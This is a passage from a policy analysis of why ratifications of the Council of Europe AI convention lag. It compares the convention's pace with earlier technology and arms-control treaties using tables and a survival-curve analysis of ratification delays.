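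Seven other signatories are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. They would have to adopt the AI Act before joining, so they too may want to prepare for the Act and the convention together. This could take them much longer than the EEA countries, because candidates have to adopt all EU law and can choose which parts to tackle first.

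EU candidates that make quick progress might also join before ratifying the convention. Montenegro hopes to join in 2028. If it hasn't ratified by then, it would probably leave ratification to the EU, as current members do, and there would be one fewer country that could help bring the convention into force.

Ukraine's plans are clearer than those of most other candidates for ratification. It signed the convention in May 2025 and needs its parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, to ratify it, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI*. The agency wrote that the convention would enter into force after the Rada ratified it, but that would take more than one further ratification.

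The Ukrainian government wanted to settle its principles for safe AI before adding AI to Diia, its app for public services, and Mriya, an app for schools. It plans to offer companies guidance and tools, including HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Using HUDERIA is voluntary, and each country can adapt it.

Ukraine's plan for companies requires little or no new legislation, which should make ratification easier than in Switzerland. The war is an obvious reason for delay, but parliament has continued to approve treaties during it. In August 2024 it approved the Rome Statute, which Ukraine had signed in 2000.

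Armenia signed only in January 2026, so its delay is too short to draw much from. The delays of three of the candidates, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Albania, are also too short. Andorra and San Marino have had since the opening day to ratify. The reason they haven't is unclear, but small states often have only a handful of officials to deal with treaties, and a convention on AI may be a low priority.

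Andorra, San Marino and Liechtenstein have fewer than 200,000 people between them, but each one's ratification would count as much as Britain's towards bringing the convention into force. If all three and Uruguay ratified, the convention would enter into force with the EU as its only large party, and most of the countries whose companies lead in AI would still be outside it.

### Canada, Japan and the other non-members

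One of the four ratifications still needed could come from a country outside the Council of Europe. Besides the United States, the candidates are Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay.

Canada signed in February 2025, a month after its main AI bill, which would have regulated companies' use of high-impact AI systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued. Since 2019, the federal government has required its agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them. Canada therefore already has some of the rules that Switzerland still lacks, although they do not cover the provinces. The Canadian government can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, but it normally lays the treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days and gets any necessary legislation passed first.

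Japan signed on the same day and passed its own AI law that May. The law promotes AI development and relies mainly on guidance and cooperation, without penalties for companies. This would fit the convention's weaker option for the private sector, so Japan may not need much more legislation for companies. It could still need to make some changes to meet its duties towards people affected by public authorities.

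These facts make ratification by Canada or Japan look feasible, but they do not explain why neither has ratified. Nor do they explain why Israel, which signed on the opening day, and Uruguay, which signed a year later, have not.

### Does the delay show diligence or indifference?

States have a good legal reason to change their law before ratifying, because once a treaty binds them they cannot use their own law as an excuse for breaking it. If Switzerland ratified first and its voters then rejected the new law in a referendum, it would have promised other countries a system of impact assessments that it had no power to introduce. On this view, slow ratification can be a sign that a government takes the convention seriously, and quick ratification by a state that has changed nothing should be more worrying.

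The convention requires so little of its signatories that indifference may explain some of the delay. The EU already had its main AI law when it signed and still took 20 months to ratify, so legal preparation cannot explain every delay.

Ratifying before a state's legislation is ready is also less risky than it looks. No party has to carry out the convention until it enters into force, which cannot happen until more than three months after the fifth ratification. A state that ratified now could finish its legislation in the meantime. It would still be taking a risk, because it could not control how quickly others ratified, and a legislative process like Switzerland's would take much longer than three months.

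A fair test of a government's diligence is whether it has identified the laws it needs to change and set dates for changing them. Switzerland has done both, so diligence better explains its delay than indifference does, even though its timetable has slipped and its plan is cautious. The UK has done neither, and its ministers say that existing law can meet most of the convention's requirements. If they are right, they have little reason to keep waiting. Indifference explains the UK's delay better than diligence does, although the government could easily prove otherwise by laying the convention before Parliament.

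The United States fits neither description, because its present government opposes this kind of international commitment. Norway can plausibly be called diligent, since it is preparing to apply the AI Act and has accepted the stricter option for companies. Iceland and Liechtenstein may be diligent too, but the evidence is weaker. Ukraine has announced practical steps, but it could take most of them without ratifying. There is too little evidence to place Canada, Japan or most of the smaller signatories in either group.

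## Is the AI convention slower than earlier technology treaties?

Two years and three months after it opened for signature, the AI convention has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. That is slow, but not unusually slow for a technology treaty. Thirteen of its signatories also signed a recent data protection treaty, and none of them has yet left the AI convention unratified for longer than it left that treaty unratified.

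### Four treaties to compare

Four other treaties deal with digital technology and expect states to have certain laws or powers at home:

- The Budapest Convention is the usual name for the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty.
- Its Second Additional Protocol helps investigators in one country obtain electronic evidence from another, partly by letting them go straight to service providers.
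- Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention as updated by a protocol of 2018, which states must ratify separately.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime covers much of the same ground as the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Ratified or acceded | Signed only | Time to entry into force |
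|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 23 November 2001 | 5 | 82 | 2 | 2 years 7 months |
| Convention 108+ | 10 October 2018 | 38 | 34 | 12 | Not in force after 8 years 1 month |
| Second Additional Protocol | 12 May 2022 | 5 | 4 | 48 | Not in force after 4 years 6 months |
| AI convention | 5 September 2024 | 5 | 1 | 20 | Not in force after 2 years 3 months |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 25 October 2025 | 40 | 3 | 93 | Not in force after 1 year 1 month |

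The waiting times run to early December 2026. The counts are the latest available, and the oldest of them date from July.

The Budapest Convention, the only one of the five in force, gained its 82nd party in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). But it took effect long before it had many parties. The lists in the Council of Europe's *Milestones* add up to 11 parties by the end of 2005, 30 by the end of 2010 and 47 by the end of 2015. Germany joined between 2006 and 2010, and the UK, Canada and Japan not until 2011 to 2015. The AI convention could likewise enter into force years before most of its larger signatories ratify it.

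Twenty-two states signed the Second Additional Protocol on the day it opened. Serbia ratified it after nine months and Japan after 15. The next ratifications came two and a half years later, from Hungary in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Japan made ratification easier for itself with a reservation that lets it opt out of the article on ordering companies abroad to hand over subscribers' details. Fifteen of the AI convention's 21 signatories have also signed this protocol, and of those 15 only Japan has ratified it.

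Convention 108+ needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Moldova ratified most recently, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). Ratifications fell from eleven in 2023 to none in 2024, followed by two in 2025 and one in the first half of 2026.

The UN cybercrime convention has attracted signatures much faster than ratifications. Seventy-two states and organisations signed it during a two-day ceremony in Hanoi, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 78 signatories by July 2026. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) put the total at 96 by 4 December. Ratifications stayed at three over the same five months. The rise in signatures may partly reflect a deadline, since states can sign only until the end of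 December.

Even Russia, which first proposed the UN cybercrime convention, has been slow to ratify it. The government planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Governments are discussing a protocol that would add new crimes to the convention, some involving AI, but they have yet to agree on the rules for the conference that will oversee the convention (Anjum and Abdalla, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, 2026). The main dispute is over how far campaign groups and other outsiders can take part.

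### How much the threshold matters

Convention 108+ looks like the slowest of the five treaties largely because it needs 38 ratifications. It received its fifth, from Poland, in June 2020, 20 months after it opened for signature. Under the AI convention's rules, it would have entered into force that October.

It is therefore fairer to compare how long each treaty took to reach five ratifications:

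- Convention 108+ took 20 months.
- The Budapest Convention took almost 28 months.
- The AI convention is still four short after 27 months.
- The Second Additional Protocol was still one short in September 2026, after 52 months.
- The UN convention is two short after 13 months.

On this measure the AI convention is clearly slower than Convention 108+. It will also be slower than the Budapest Convention unless four more ratifications arrive by the end of December 2026, which is very unlikely. It could still be faster than the Second Additional Protocol, which has the same threshold and more than twice as many signatories.

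Part of the explanation is that most of the countries that ratified earlier treaties first are now in the EU, which has ratified the AI convention in place of its members. The first five to ratify the Budapest Convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. For Convention 108+ they were Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania, Serbia and Poland. Only Albania and Serbia are outside the EU. Albania signed the AI convention in June 2026, and Serbia has not signed it.

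### Counting the states that are still waiting

Another way to compare treaties is by how long a typical signatory takes to ratify. Averaging the delays of only the states that have ratified makes ratification look faster than it is.

The UN convention is an extreme case. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified it an average of five months after signing. That average covers only the quickest states, because it leaves out the other 93 signatories, which have not yet ratified. Most of them signed more than a year ago.

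The bias shrinks as a treaty ages, but it can last for years. At the end of 2020, ten states had ratified Convention 108+, after an average of 13 months. By July 2026, 34 states had ratified it, and the average had risen to two years and nine months because it now included slower states. If the UK ratified now, its delay of more than eight years would raise the average further.

A survival curve avoids most of this problem. Medical researchers use it in trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their full survival time is unknown. For a treaty, the curve shows the share of signatories that have not ratified at each point after signing. States that have yet to ratify are included up to the date they were last observed.

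The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier method, works like this:

1. Measure each state's delay from its own signature, so that a state that signed in 2018 and one that signed in 2023 both start at zero.
2. Each time a state ratifies, count how many states were still waiting after the same length of time, including that one.
3. Work out what fraction of them remain after it ratifies.
4. Multiply the share still waiting by that fraction, and go on to the next ratification.

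The table applies this to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, which run to July 2026, and groups the results by year to keep them readable.

| Year after signing | Waiting at the start | Ratified during the year | Dropped out of the count | Share still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 5 | 0 | 89% |
| 2 | 41 | 7 | 0 | 74% |
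| 3 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 59% |
| 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 31% |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 26% |
| 7 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 24% |

After three years, 27 of the 46 signatories (58.7%) had not ratified. This is a simple proportion because all 46 had at least three years in which to do so.

The fourth year needs more care, because two states dropped out of the count partway through:

- Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified just after three years, which left 26 of 27 waiting.
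- Cabo Verde then dropped out, because it had signed in June 2023 and there was nothing more to observe.
- Moldova ratified next, which left 24 of 25.
- Russia dropped out after about three years and five months, because the depositary treated its signature as suspended from March 2022.
- Five more states ratified, which left 18 of 23.

The share still waiting after four years is therefore 58.7% × 26/27 × 24/25 × 18/23, or 42%.

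The curve falls below one half at three years and seven months, which means half the signatories had ratified by then. This median delay is ten months longer than the average for finished ratifications. About a quarter of signatories had still not ratified after seven years, and the curve cannot show whether they ever will.

The method assumes that states that drop out would have gone on to ratify at the same rate as the rest. That is reasonable for Cabo Verde, which signed late, but not for Russia, which left the Council of Europe in 2022. Treating Russia as still waiting would raise the final figure only from 24% to 25%.

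It is too early to draw a useful curve for the AI convention, which has one ratification and many recent signatures. But it is possible to compare the signatories that joined on each treaty's opening day and see how many ratified within two years:

| Treaty | Signed on the opening day | Ratified within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 108+ | 21 | 3 |
| Second Additional Protocol | 22 | 2 |
| AI convention | 10 | 1 |

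These rates are 14%, 9% and 10%, so the AI convention has been ratified at about the same rate as the others. Its one ratification came from the EU, and none of the nine states that signed that day has ratified it. But if each of those states had a 14% chance of ratifying within two years, the rate for the first signatories of Convention 108+, there would still be about a one in four chance that none of them would.

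States that signed Convention 108+ after its opening day ratified much faster. Nine of these 25 states (36%) ratified within two years of signing. Mauritius signed and ratified on the same day, and Malta ratified four months after signing. A state that misses the ceremony has more time to prepare before it signs, and it may wait to sign until it is nearly ready to ratify. This is mildly encouraging for the AI convention, since 11 of its 21 signatories signed after its opening day.

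### The same states on data protection

Differences in ratification speed between treaties may reflect which states signed them. Comparing the same states across treaties can avoid this problem. Thirteen of the AI convention's signatories also signed Convention 108+, which came from the same organisation, covers a related subject and also tends to require changes in domestic law.

The last column gives the date on which each state would ratify the AI convention if it took as long as it did to ratify Convention 108+.

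| State | Delay on Convention 108+ | Signed the AI convention | Would ratify at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 6 months | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Liechtenstein | 2 years 5 months | February 2025 | August 2027 |
| Moldova | 3 years 3 months | September 2024 | December 2027 |
| North Macedonia | 2 years | May 2026 | April 2028 |
| Andorra | 3 years 9 months | September 2024 | May 2028 |
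| Armenia | 2 years 4 months | January 2026 | May 2028 |
| Uruguay | 2 years 10 months | September 2025 | June 2028 |
| Iceland | 4 years 2 months | September 2024 | November 2028 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 3 years | December 2025 | December 2028 |
| San Marino | 4 years 4 months | September 2024 | January 2029 |
| Switzerland | 3 years 10 months | March 2025 | January 2029 |
| Norway | Not ratified after 7 years 9 months | September 2024 | – |
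| United Kingdom | Not ratified after 7 years 9 months | September 2024 | – |

Every date in the last column is still in the future, so the lack of ratifications is roughly in line with these states' own records and need not mean that they have a particular problem with AI. Albania will be the first to exceed its earlier delay, within days, unless it ratifies before then.

If countries kept to their earlier pace, the AI convention would reach its threshold in April 2028, with ratifications from Albania, Liechtenstein, Moldova and North Macedonia. It would then enter into force on 1 August 2028, almost four years after it opened.

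That date illustrates the pattern and is not a forecast. This is partly because it leaves out seven signatories of the AI convention that never signed Convention 108+: Canada, Georgia, Israel, Japan, Montenegro, Ukraine and the United States. Any of them could ratify earlier, and Ukraine is a plausible candidate.

A state's delay on one treaty can also be a poor guide to its delay on the next, even on the same subject. Japan joined the Budapest Convention at least nine years after it opened, but ratified the Second Additional Protocol in 15 months. Albania ratified Convention 108+ six months after signing it, but this may be just as unrepresentative, since Albania signed more than three years after the treaty opened and had plenty of time to prepare.

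How quickly a government ratifies a treaty depends largely on what else it is doing. Switzerland ratified Convention 108+ on 7 September 2023, six days after its new data protection law took effect. It had delayed ratifying because it needed to finish that law, which it had begun drafting before the treaty opened. Its AI law is at an earlier stage, so January 2029 may be optimistic.

Norway and Iceland are harder to explain this way. Both had applied the EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, since July 2018, three months before Convention 108+ opened for signature. They already had most of the necessary rules in place, yet Iceland took more than four years to ratify and Norway still has not, although it has applied the treaty provisionally since 2019. This gives less reason to expect the two countries to ratify the AI convention soon after they adopt the EU's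 AI Act.

The UK's record is the most discouraging. The country took nine and a half years to ratify the Budapest Convention and has yet to ratify Convention 108+ or the Second Additional Protocol. Its silence on the AI convention is consistent with its slowness in ratifying earlier technology treaties.

### Is Council of Europe procedure to blame?

Four of the five treaties in the comparison come from the Council of Europe, so its procedure might be slowing them down. If so, its other treaties should be slow too.

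The AI convention can be compared with a convention to set up an international claims commission for Ukraine. The commission will decide how much compensation is due for damage caused by Russia's invasion, and it will operate within the Council of Europe's framework. Thirty-five states and the EU signed the Ukraine convention when it opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. Lithuania's parliament approved it unanimously on 4 June 2026, and Norway's did the same later that month, according to Ukrinform's *Norway ratifies Convention establishing Claims Commission for Ukraine*.

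These votes are not yet ratification in international law, but they are informative because much of the delay usually occurs during domestic approval. Norway completed that stage about six months after the claims convention opened for signature. It has had more than two years to ratify the AI convention and eight years to ratify Convention 108+.

The Council of Europe's convention on environmental crime, which opened for signature after the AI convention, supports the same conclusion. On 17 September 2026, Latvia became the first member state to ratify it (Council of Europe, 2026). Latvia signed Convention 108+ on its opening day in 2018 but has still not ratified it.

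Procedure explains very little of the delay. Once a treaty is open, the organisation mainly has to receive and record each state's instrument, and a state that is ready can sign and ratify on the same day, as Mauritius did. The only fixed delay is the waiting period after the required number of states have ratified, which has not yet begun for the AI convention.

The two quick cases don't show that the AI convention could have moved as fast. Support for Ukraine gave governments an urgent political reason to act on the claims convention, which creates an international body without requiring states to regulate their own companies or public agencies. Latvia had a head start on environmental crime because EU members already had to bring similar rules into national law by May 2026. The AI convention has no comparable urgency, and several signatories still have to write the laws they would need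 to comply.

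## How long did arms treaties wait, and what stopped some of them?

Arms treaties are a harder test than the technology treaties because they require governments to give up weapons or sales they may think they need. Most of the main ones still entered into force within about four years of opening for signature.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Entered into force | Wait | Notable states outside on that date |
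|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 43, including the US, UK and Soviet Union | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 22, including the same three | 26 March 1975 | 2 years 11 months | China, France |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 65 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | Russia, North Korea, Syria |
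| Arms Trade Treaty | 3 June 2013 | 50 | 24 December 2014 | 1 year 6 months | US, Russia, China |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 20 September 2017 | 50 | 22 January 2021 | 3 years 4 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The AI convention has waited two years and three months, which is still within this range. But these treaties needed between 22 and 65 ratifications, and the AI convention needs only five. Even the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, had its fifth ratification ten months after it opened, going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. One likely reason for the faster start is that a state without the banned arms has little to change when it joins an arms ban. Fiji, the first country to ratify the test ban, had no testing programme to close, whereas almost any government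 that joins the AI convention has public agencies that use AI or soon will.

A treaty can enter into force before the states that matter most have joined. France and China, two of the five nuclear powers of the time, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. West Germany and Japan, which both had the industry to build a bomb, did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976. The treaty had 191 parties by May 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, but it took decades to reach that number.

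States with nuclear weapons may never join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined it, none of them with nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). In recent years the treaty has gained parties at roughly the same pace as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age.

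How long a treaty waits to take effect depends largely on whether its ratification threshold names particular states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by three named nuclear powers, so any of them could delay it for everyone. President Lyndon Johnson sent it to the Senate eight days after it opened for signature, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August and the Senate adjourned without voting, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. President Richard Nixon revived it in February 1969, a month after taking office, and the Senate approved it in March.

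The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, but they could come from any states. In September 1996 the Clinton administration called off a Senate vote on the convention for lack of support. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification the next month, starting a 180-day countdown to the convention's entry into force. Neither the United States nor Russia, which held the world's largest stockpiles, had ratified by then. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before the countdown ended. The chapter "Bungling a No-Brainer" in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) covers the episode.

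### The test-ban treaty and its 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that earlier treaties allowed. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty.

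None of this has brought the treaty into force. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the 44 as the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

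The list was so demanding because a country with a reactor might one day make a bomb, and because some of the established nuclear powers did not want to stop testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to carry on or start. But India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. It then blocked agreement in Geneva, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly instead. When the treaty opened for signature, it therefore could not enter into force without India, which had already refused to sign.

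Requiring all 44 states to ratify would have been risky even without India. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 doing so would be about 10%. At 98% each, it would be only 41%. In practice, the decisions are linked. Pakistan watches India, and China is probably waiting for the United States. One important ratification might therefore lead to others, but for now each state that has not ratified gives another an excuse not to.

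The test ban treaty would have entered into force in January 2000 under the Arms Trade Treaty's threshold of 50 ratifications. Mexico and Romania took it past 50 on 5 October 1999. The U.S. Senate voted against ratifying it eight days later.

### The Senate's rejection in 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the test-ban treaty the day it opened for signature and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until Clinton submitted two other agreements that Helms opposed, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and an agreement on missile defence.

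In the autumn of 1999, after Democrats had pressed for action on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Senate's Republican leadership offered them a vote within two weeks. They accepted, then found that they had far too few votes. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few determined opponents refused to allow one. The treaty needed 67 votes, but on 13 October only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against.

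Opponents argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American nuclear weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories lent some support to the first argument by testifying that the computer-based programme meant to replace testing was still years from being proven.

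The argument that countries could cheat undetected has weakened since 1999, when the treaty's monitoring network was at an early stage. The network is now about 90% complete, yet no president has come close to getting the votes for ratification. Either cheating was never the deciding objection, or better detection does little to change the minds of the senators who raise it.

President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively". Republicans gained six Senate seats the following year, and Obama concentrated on New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. To get even that approved, he had to agree to a major modernisation of the American arsenal, according to *Ratification Premium*, a study of why Democratic presidents have conceded more than Republican ones to win Senate approval of arms treaties. Donald Trump's first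 administration declined to resubmit the test ban, and Joe Biden supported it without asking for a vote.

Opponents of the treaty raised military objections and concerns about cheating, but party politics determined when the Senate voted and probably how badly the treaty lost. A president with a friendlier Senate could still seek ratification again, because the 1999 vote did not cancel the American signature.

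### Russia's reversal in 2023

Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in June 2000. In October 2023 President Vladimir Putin pointed out that the United States had never ratified it, and said that Russia's parliament could revoke Russia's ratification. The next day Vyacheslav Volodin, the chairman of the lower house, said that Washington and Brussels had "unleashed a war against our country" and called for new solutions, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project.

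On 18 October, parliament passed the bill revoking Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, and Putin signed it on 2 November. The law deleted the ratification clause from Russia's 2000 law on the treaty but kept the provisions on cooperating with its monitoring system, according to *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT)*, by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

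In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. The treaty was not in force, so Russia had only an interim obligation, which the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, points out it still has as a signatory. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Revoking Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2023) was therefore imprecise in reporting that under the law Russia would no longer be bound by the ban, since the ban had never bound it. Russia said that it was mirroring the United States, which is legally accurate because both countries have signed the treaty and neither now has a ratification in place.

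Taking back the ratification was also easier than withdrawing from a treaty already in force. Once the test ban is in force, a party that wants to leave must give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but those rules did not yet apply. Any treaty that has not entered into force has the same weakness. Until the AI convention does, the EU could probably withdraw its ratification without giving the notice required of parties.

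### The nine states still missing

Thirty-five of the 44 listed states have ratified the test ban. The other nine have different reasons for staying out.

| State | Signed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 September 1996 | Opposition in the Senate |
| Russia | 24 September 1996 | Withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the US |
| China | 24 September 1996 | Concern for its own arsenal, and probably the US position |
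| Iran | 24 September 1996 | Wants steps towards disarmament; objects to Israel's regional grouping |
| Israel | 25 September 1996 | Regional security and its standing in the treaty's bodies |
| Egypt | 14 October 1996 | Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| India | No | Wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament |
| Pakistan | No | Rivalry with India |
| North Korea | No | Its own weapons programme |

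The dispute over regional groupings shows how other conflicts can complicate a test ban. The treaty places Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia. When Iran signed, it declared that Israel's inclusion would make it very hard to form the treaty's Executive Council, because states in the group would be in confrontation with one another. Israel replied that the declaration had no legal basis. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Lebanon made almost the same objection in 2005 but ratified three years later. A government that wants to ratify can evidently accept the grouping, so it is probably not what keeps Iran from ratifying.

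Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 listed states to ratify, in February 2012, although the Council on Foreign Relations still includes it among those that have not. The number of ratifications among the 44 has since fallen. In a 2025 joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters of the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among these states.

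The test ban treaty's prospects have, if anything, got worse. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Neither had carried out a nuclear explosion by September 2026.

### START II: two legislatures, two different packages

START II had a much simpler requirement than the test ban, because only the United States and Russia had to ratify it. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, on which Russia relied heavily.

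Bush left office 17 days after signing START II. The treaty could not take effect before its predecessor, START I, which was delayed until December 1994 while Ukraine settled the future of the Soviet weapons on its territory. The U.S. Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4.

Russia's parliament took another four years. Many members disliked giving up the country's heaviest missiles and also used the treaty to protest NATO's expansion. They put off votes after the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998 and again when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999.

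Meanwhile, the treaty's January 2003 deadline for both sides to finish their cuts was becoming unrealistic. In September 1997 the two governments signed a protocol that moved it to the end of 2007. On the same day they signed agreements on which missile defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed.

The Duma, Russia's lower house, approved START II in April 2000, soon after Putin's election. But under the Russian law approving it, the treaty could take effect only once the United States had also ratified the 1997 protocol and the missile defence agreements. The Senate had approved only the original treaty. Clinton never submitted the protocol or the agreements to the Senate, because many Republican senators wanted broader missile defences and would probably have rejected the agreements.

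President George W. Bush then took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002. A day later, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its interim obligation under START II. That ended START II nine and a half years after it was signed.

The immediate cause of the treaty's failure was its link to missile defence, but the delay gave that link more chances to block it. If Russia had voted in 1996, the Senate would have had no new deadline to approve. Russia might still have insisted that the ABM Treaty survive, which Soviet and Russian governments had long treated as a condition of cutting their own missiles.

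The two countries kept cutting their arsenals anyway. In May 2002 they signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and took effect a year later. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, attributes the quick negotiation to the remaining goodwill between the two sides. The new treaty was also far looser than START II. It was a few pages long and had neither START II's ban on multiple-warhead missiles nor any inspection rules of its own.

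### The United States and the Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. The United States had proposed a ban on exporting gas, which the conference turned into a ban on using it. The United States signed the protocol on 17 June 1925 and deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975, almost fifty years later.

Ratification should have been easy. A few years earlier, the Senate had approved a treaty with a similar ban on gas without a dissenting vote, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*. That treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

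This time General Amos Fries, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led an organised campaign against the protocol with the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history. They argued that gas was humane, that it shortened wars, and that no treaty could stop other countries from developing it in secret. According to an encyclopedia entry published by EBSCO, they often cited the statistic that a quarter of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3% of gas casualties. The protocol's supporters had no comparable organisation, and after one day of debate on the Senate floor in 1926, they withdrew it to avoid a defeat.

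The protocol then sat in committee for two decades, until President Harry Truman withdrew it in 1947 along with other inactive treaties. By the time Nixon sent it back to the Senate in August 1970, the original argument was largely over. He had already renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons and all use of biological ones.

The new obstacle was Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. The Nixon administration argued that the protocol did not cover either. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3 for the opposite view. The Senate committee, chaired by the Democrat J. William Fulbright, refused to approve the protocol on Nixon's terms and put it aside.

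The committee also held back the Biological Weapons Convention until it had resolved the dispute over tear gas, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*. No senator on the committee seems to have opposed the convention, but it could not enter into force without the United States, so the dispute delayed the ban worldwide.

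President Gerald Ford's administration ended the impasse in December 1974. It kept the American interpretation of the protocol but promised, as a matter of national policy, to give up the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with exceptions such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing downed aircrew. The committee asked what would stop a later president from widening these exceptions. Fred Iklé, the director of the government's arms control agency, answered that there was no formal legal obstacle, but that the political repercussions could be extremely grave. The committee unanimously approved both treaties two days later, and the full Senate did the same within the week.

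The Geneva Protocol failed in 1926 because of military and industrial opposition, and again after 1970 because of a dispute over the Vietnam War. By 1975 the text was still the same, but opinion about gas had changed, the war was nearly over, and a non-binding promise was enough to settle the remaining disagreement.

### Could the same causes stop an AI agreement?

The AI convention avoids most of these problems. It excludes defence, requires no state to give up a capability and can enter into force even if the EU, which has already ratified, is the only major AI power to join. The arms treaties are a better guide to an agreement in which rivals such as the United States and China would limit their most capable systems or their military uses of AI.

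Such an agreement would be very exposed to linkage, because a single legislature or leader can withhold consent until they get something else they want. Disputes over Czechoslovakia, missile defence and tear gas held up these treaties, and none of them was about whether the treaty itself was a good idea. The United States and China have many disputes that could delay an agreement in the same way, including Taiwan and export controls on advanced chips.

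A change of government could likewise help or harm an AI treaty's chances of ratification. Nixon revived the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the younger Bush ended the remaining hope for START II. Long waits are more dangerous when the technology is changing quickly. START II needed a new deadline less than five years after signing, and the protocol that set it also had to be ratified. An AI treaty that limited computing power or capabilities measured by tests could need revising much sooner, and each revision might require another vote.

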